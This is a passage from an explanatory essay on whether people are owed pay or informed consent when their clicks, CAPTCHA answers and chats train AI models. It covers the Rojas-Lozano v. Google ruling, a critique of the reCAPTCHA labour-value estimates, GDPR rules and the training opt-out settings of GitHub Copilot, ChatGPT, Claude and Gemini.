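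The first premise is well supported for feedback in bulk. For example, GitHub reports that training its models on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot raised the acceptance rates of suggestions in several programming languages.

The second premise is false of most implicit feedback, because people would have clicked or watched the same things if nobody had kept a record. Similarly, a customer does no work for the sale when a hairdresser sells their cut hair to a wigmaker, though they may still want to know about it. Typing an extra word in a CAPTCHA is different, because users have to do that additional work before they can continue.

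Whether the third premise is true depends on the company and on whom it told. Google told website owners that CAPTCHAs produced labels, but in one version of its prompt it told visitors only that typing the words was "necessary to prevent automated signups".

Opponents mostly dispute the fourth premise. They argue that the service already compensates users, since someone who types a word gets a free email account or a website with less spam, and that each contribution is tiny. Ten seconds of typing is worth about two cents at the US minimum wage. The law professor Eric Goldman argues in his blog post *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* that the two sides of an exchange rarely gain equally, and that an unequal gain alone shouldn't give anyone a legal claim.

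The small value of each person's contribution is a good reason not to pay people individually, but a weaker reason to give them nothing. If each contribution is worth two cents, those of 100 million people are worth $2 million. A company could repay people collectively, for instance by publishing the labels.

### *Rojas-Lozano v. Google*

In August 2014 Gabriela Rojas-Lozano of Massachusetts had to type two words to open a Gmail account. The following January she sued Google, and later sought to represent everyone in the US who had solved a reCAPTCHA while using a Google service. She claimed that only one of the words served a security purpose, and that Google profited from people's transcriptions of the other without telling them.

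A federal court in California dismissed *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (Corley, 2016) without allowing the plaintiff to amend her complaint. Most of her claims failed because she had not alleged that knowing about the second word would have changed what she did. The consumer law she relied on required Google to disclose the fact only if a reasonable customer would think it important in deciding how to act. Her lawyer said at the hearing that he hadn't asked her whether she would have refused. Judge Jacqueline Corley thought it defied common sense that anyone would give up a free email account over one word.

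The judge also found that she had suffered no loss, writing that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage". In an earlier case, Facebook users had been able to sue when the company put their names and photographs in advertisements, because California law specifically protects people from unauthorized commercial use of their identity. Rojas-Lozano could not point to a law that put a value on a few seconds of typing. The wage laws she cited didn't apply because she wasn't an employee.

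Her other claims failed for narrower reasons:

- Gmail's terms of service specified California law, which ruled out her claim under Massachusetts law.
- One California statute covers only goods and services, and the judge decided that reCAPTCHA was neither.
- The practice was not unfair, because any harm from typing one word did not outweigh the free account and the improvements to Google Maps and Google Books.
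- A claim that Google had unjustly enriched itself required some underlying wrong, and she had not shown one.

Judge Corley mainly considered whether Rojas-Lozano would have refused the account. But Google could have given her the account while requiring only one word. Her lawyers argued that the second word took extra time and labour that she wouldn't have given if Google hadn't required it. Corley answered that this still depended on whether disclosure would have changed her behaviour. Disclosure alone could hardly have done so, because she couldn't decline the second word and still get the account.

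Typing reCAPTCHA's two words took no longer than typing an ordinary CAPTCHA, so Rojas-Lozano would probably have spent just as much time on the ordinary kind.

The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so she made no findings about what Google told visitors or how much it earned. She also declined to decide whether Gmail itself would count as a service under the California statute, calling that a closer question. The complaint was about transcribing text, so the case did not test whether a company may train AI on people's answers.

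### The estimate of 819 million hours

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, tried to add up everyone's time. They estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion in wages, and that the resulting labels were worth between $8.75 billion and $32.3 billion. Their calculation goes like this:

| | Distorted text | Version 2 (checkboxes and pictures) |
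|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs per day | 100 million | 100 million |
| Years in use | 5 | 9 |
| Total CAPTCHAs | 183 billion | 329 billion |
| Average time | 9.8 seconds | 3.53 seconds |
| Total time | 497 million hours | 322 million hours |
| Wages at $7.50 an hour | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| CAPTCHAs counted as labels | 183 billion | 66 billion |

The last row counts every distorted-text CAPTCHA and the 20% of version 2 CAPTCHAs that showed pictures. The total is about 250 billion labels, which Searles and colleagues multiply by a price of $35 to $129 per thousand.

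The figure of 100 million a day is the least certain part of the time estimate. It comes from a 2010 Google page, and the researchers describe it in one place as the number of daily users and in another as CAPTCHAs solved. They apply it to all 14 years. Von Ahn's 2009 figure of 400 million a week is only about 57 million a day, but use may later have grown well beyond 100 million a day.

The average time for version 2 comes from the researchers' study of 3,625 people, mostly students at the University of California, Irvine, who did not know they were taking part. An earlier study found that people took roughly twice as long, so the average may be too low. The hourly wage is slightly too high, since the US federal minimum is $7.25. Many people who solve CAPTCHAs also live in countries with much lower wages.

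Even if 819 million hours is about right, most of that time would not count as labelling. Ticking a checkbox doesn't label anything, and neither did typing the control words in the original design. The total is better evidence of how much time people spent on CAPTCHAs than of how much work Google got from them.

The estimate of the labels' value has a clearer error. It assumes that each CAPTCHA produces one label that Google could sell, but reCAPTCHA needed about 2.7 CAPTCHAs per word in its first year, and Google has denied that answers to version 2 play any role in labelling images. These corrections reduce the estimate considerably:

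| Assumption | Labels | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One label per CAPTCHA | 250 billion | $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion |
| One label per 2.7 CAPTCHAs | 93 billion | $3.2 billion to $11.9 billion |
| The same, with no labels from version 2 | 68 billion | $2.4 billion to $8.7 billion |

The 2.7 figure comes from words, so it may be wrong for pictures, where one grid could produce several labels or none. Google's denial may not cover the whole period. But even the bottom row is probably too high, because by 2013 some of the distorted text was synthetic and Google already knew the answers.

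The price is also doubtful, because it comes from a Google service that charged customers for labelling their data. A price for labels made to order isn't evidence that anyone would buy billions of labels for old words and street scenes. Searles and colleagues give no example of Google selling labels from reCAPTCHA.

*Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*, the 2025 conference version, keeps all of these figures. The researchers added a warning that they have no training in economics and that an economist might find the analysis "amateurish". The paper also keeps an estimate that reCAPTCHA's tracking cookies, small files that help websites recognise a returning browser, were worth $888 billion. This multiplies the average lifetime value of a cookie, $2.70, by all 329 billion version 2 sessions, so it counts 100 new cookies for someone who ticked the box 100 times.

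### European privacy rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) focuses on people's control over their information rather than on paying them for it. Its principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. A video service that recorded viewing times only to bill advertisers would not automatically be allowed to use those records to train a model.

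The rule probably doesn't help with the labour argument. If Google keeps the word "morning" and discards every record of who typed it, the word is no longer personal data, but the visitor still did the work of typing it.

The GDPR doesn't always require consent. A company can use personal data without asking first if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't outweigh. GitHub names AI development as such an interest for users in the UK and the European Economic Area in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Those users can object.

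Until 2 April 2026, Google was the data controller for reCAPTCHA, meaning that it decided why and how to use the data. Sheik (2026), in *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor*, announced that website owners would become the controllers on that date and Google would process data on their instructions. According to Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google may still use the data only to run and secure reCAPTCHA, and its duties as a processor now reinforce that limit.

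Some website owners doubted they had gained any control. One asked how they could give Google instructions when Google writes the contract and they can only accept it. A European data protection officer in the discussion thought the change was an improvement, because regulators had worried that Google might use the data for its other products.

Visitors to websites that use reCAPTCHA may find out less than before. Google has removed the links to its privacy policy from the reCAPTCHA badge, and website owners can hide the badge if they state somewhere that they use the service. The owners are now responsible for explaining what happens to visitors' data.

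### What the training settings cover

Most people now encounter consent as a switch in a settings menu. The companies' notices differ on what the switch controls and whether it is on or off by default.

On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training AI on data from users of Copilot's individual plans who have not opted out. Its notice is unusually clear that this data includes behaviour, such as which suggestions people accept or modify, how they navigate and which features they use. The data also includes their prompts and the code around the cursor. GitHub does not train on code that is only stored in a private repository, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while someone is working. It can share the data with Microsoft, its parent company.

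OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Its notice *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026) refers to people's "content", and another OpenAI help page gives prompts, answers, images and files as examples. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a separate setting for additional context from the user's coding environment.

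Anthropic introduced its setting for Claude in 2025. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, the company gave existing users until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose in order to continue using Claude. If they agree, Anthropic keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic describes this as a choice, but Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that the option is already on when new users sign up. The setting covers whole conversations, coding sessions and data collected through Claude for Chrome, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

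Google said in its March 2025 notice for the Gemini app that it used chats, feedback and "related product usage information" to improve its machine learning. The setting that allowed this use of chats was on by default for adults. According to a copy of the notice published by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, turning the setting off kept future chats out of training unless the user sent feedback.

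| Service | Starting position | Behaviour named in the notices |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | On | Accepted and edited suggestions, navigation, use of features, ratings |
| ChatGPT | On | Ratings |
| Claude | On for new users, according to Tom's Guide | Ratings, unspecified data from Claude for Chrome |
| Gemini | On for adults in March 2025 | Unspecified usage information, feedback |

Opting out of training has exceptions. If someone who has turned off training in ChatGPT presses thumbs-down on one answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A person who reports a wrong date at the end of a long discussion of their health could therefore make all of it available for training. Anthropic may also train on rated conversations and on conversations that its safety systems flag.

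Opting out doesn't undo past training either. Anthropic stops using stored chats in future training runs, but they remain in models it has already trained, as it explains in *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?*

The settings are least clear about behaviour that never becomes a training example. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists the features people use and the actions they take among the data the company collects, but its descriptions of the training setting mention only content. In April 2025 OpenAI used return visits to help choose which version of GPT-4o to release. Someone who had turned off training may still have influenced that choice, since OpenAI does not say that the setting removes people from A/B tests.

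These arrangements also weaken the argument that the service itself compensates users for their data. ChatGPT Plus and Copilot Pro are paid plans, yet their subscribers' data is used for training by default, while business customers' data is not. GitHub says that people who opt out keep full use of Copilot's AI features, so access doesn't depend on sharing data. Anyone who knows about the opt-out setting can refuse without losing anything, and so has a weaker complaint than Rojas-Lozano, who had to type the second word to open her account.

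People who don't know that their behavior is used to train AI have a stronger complaint than those who do. Someone who leaves the setting that allows this switched on may agree to it, not care, or never have seen the setting. Companies that treat this as agreement make the same mistake as an engineer who treats every missing click as a rejection.
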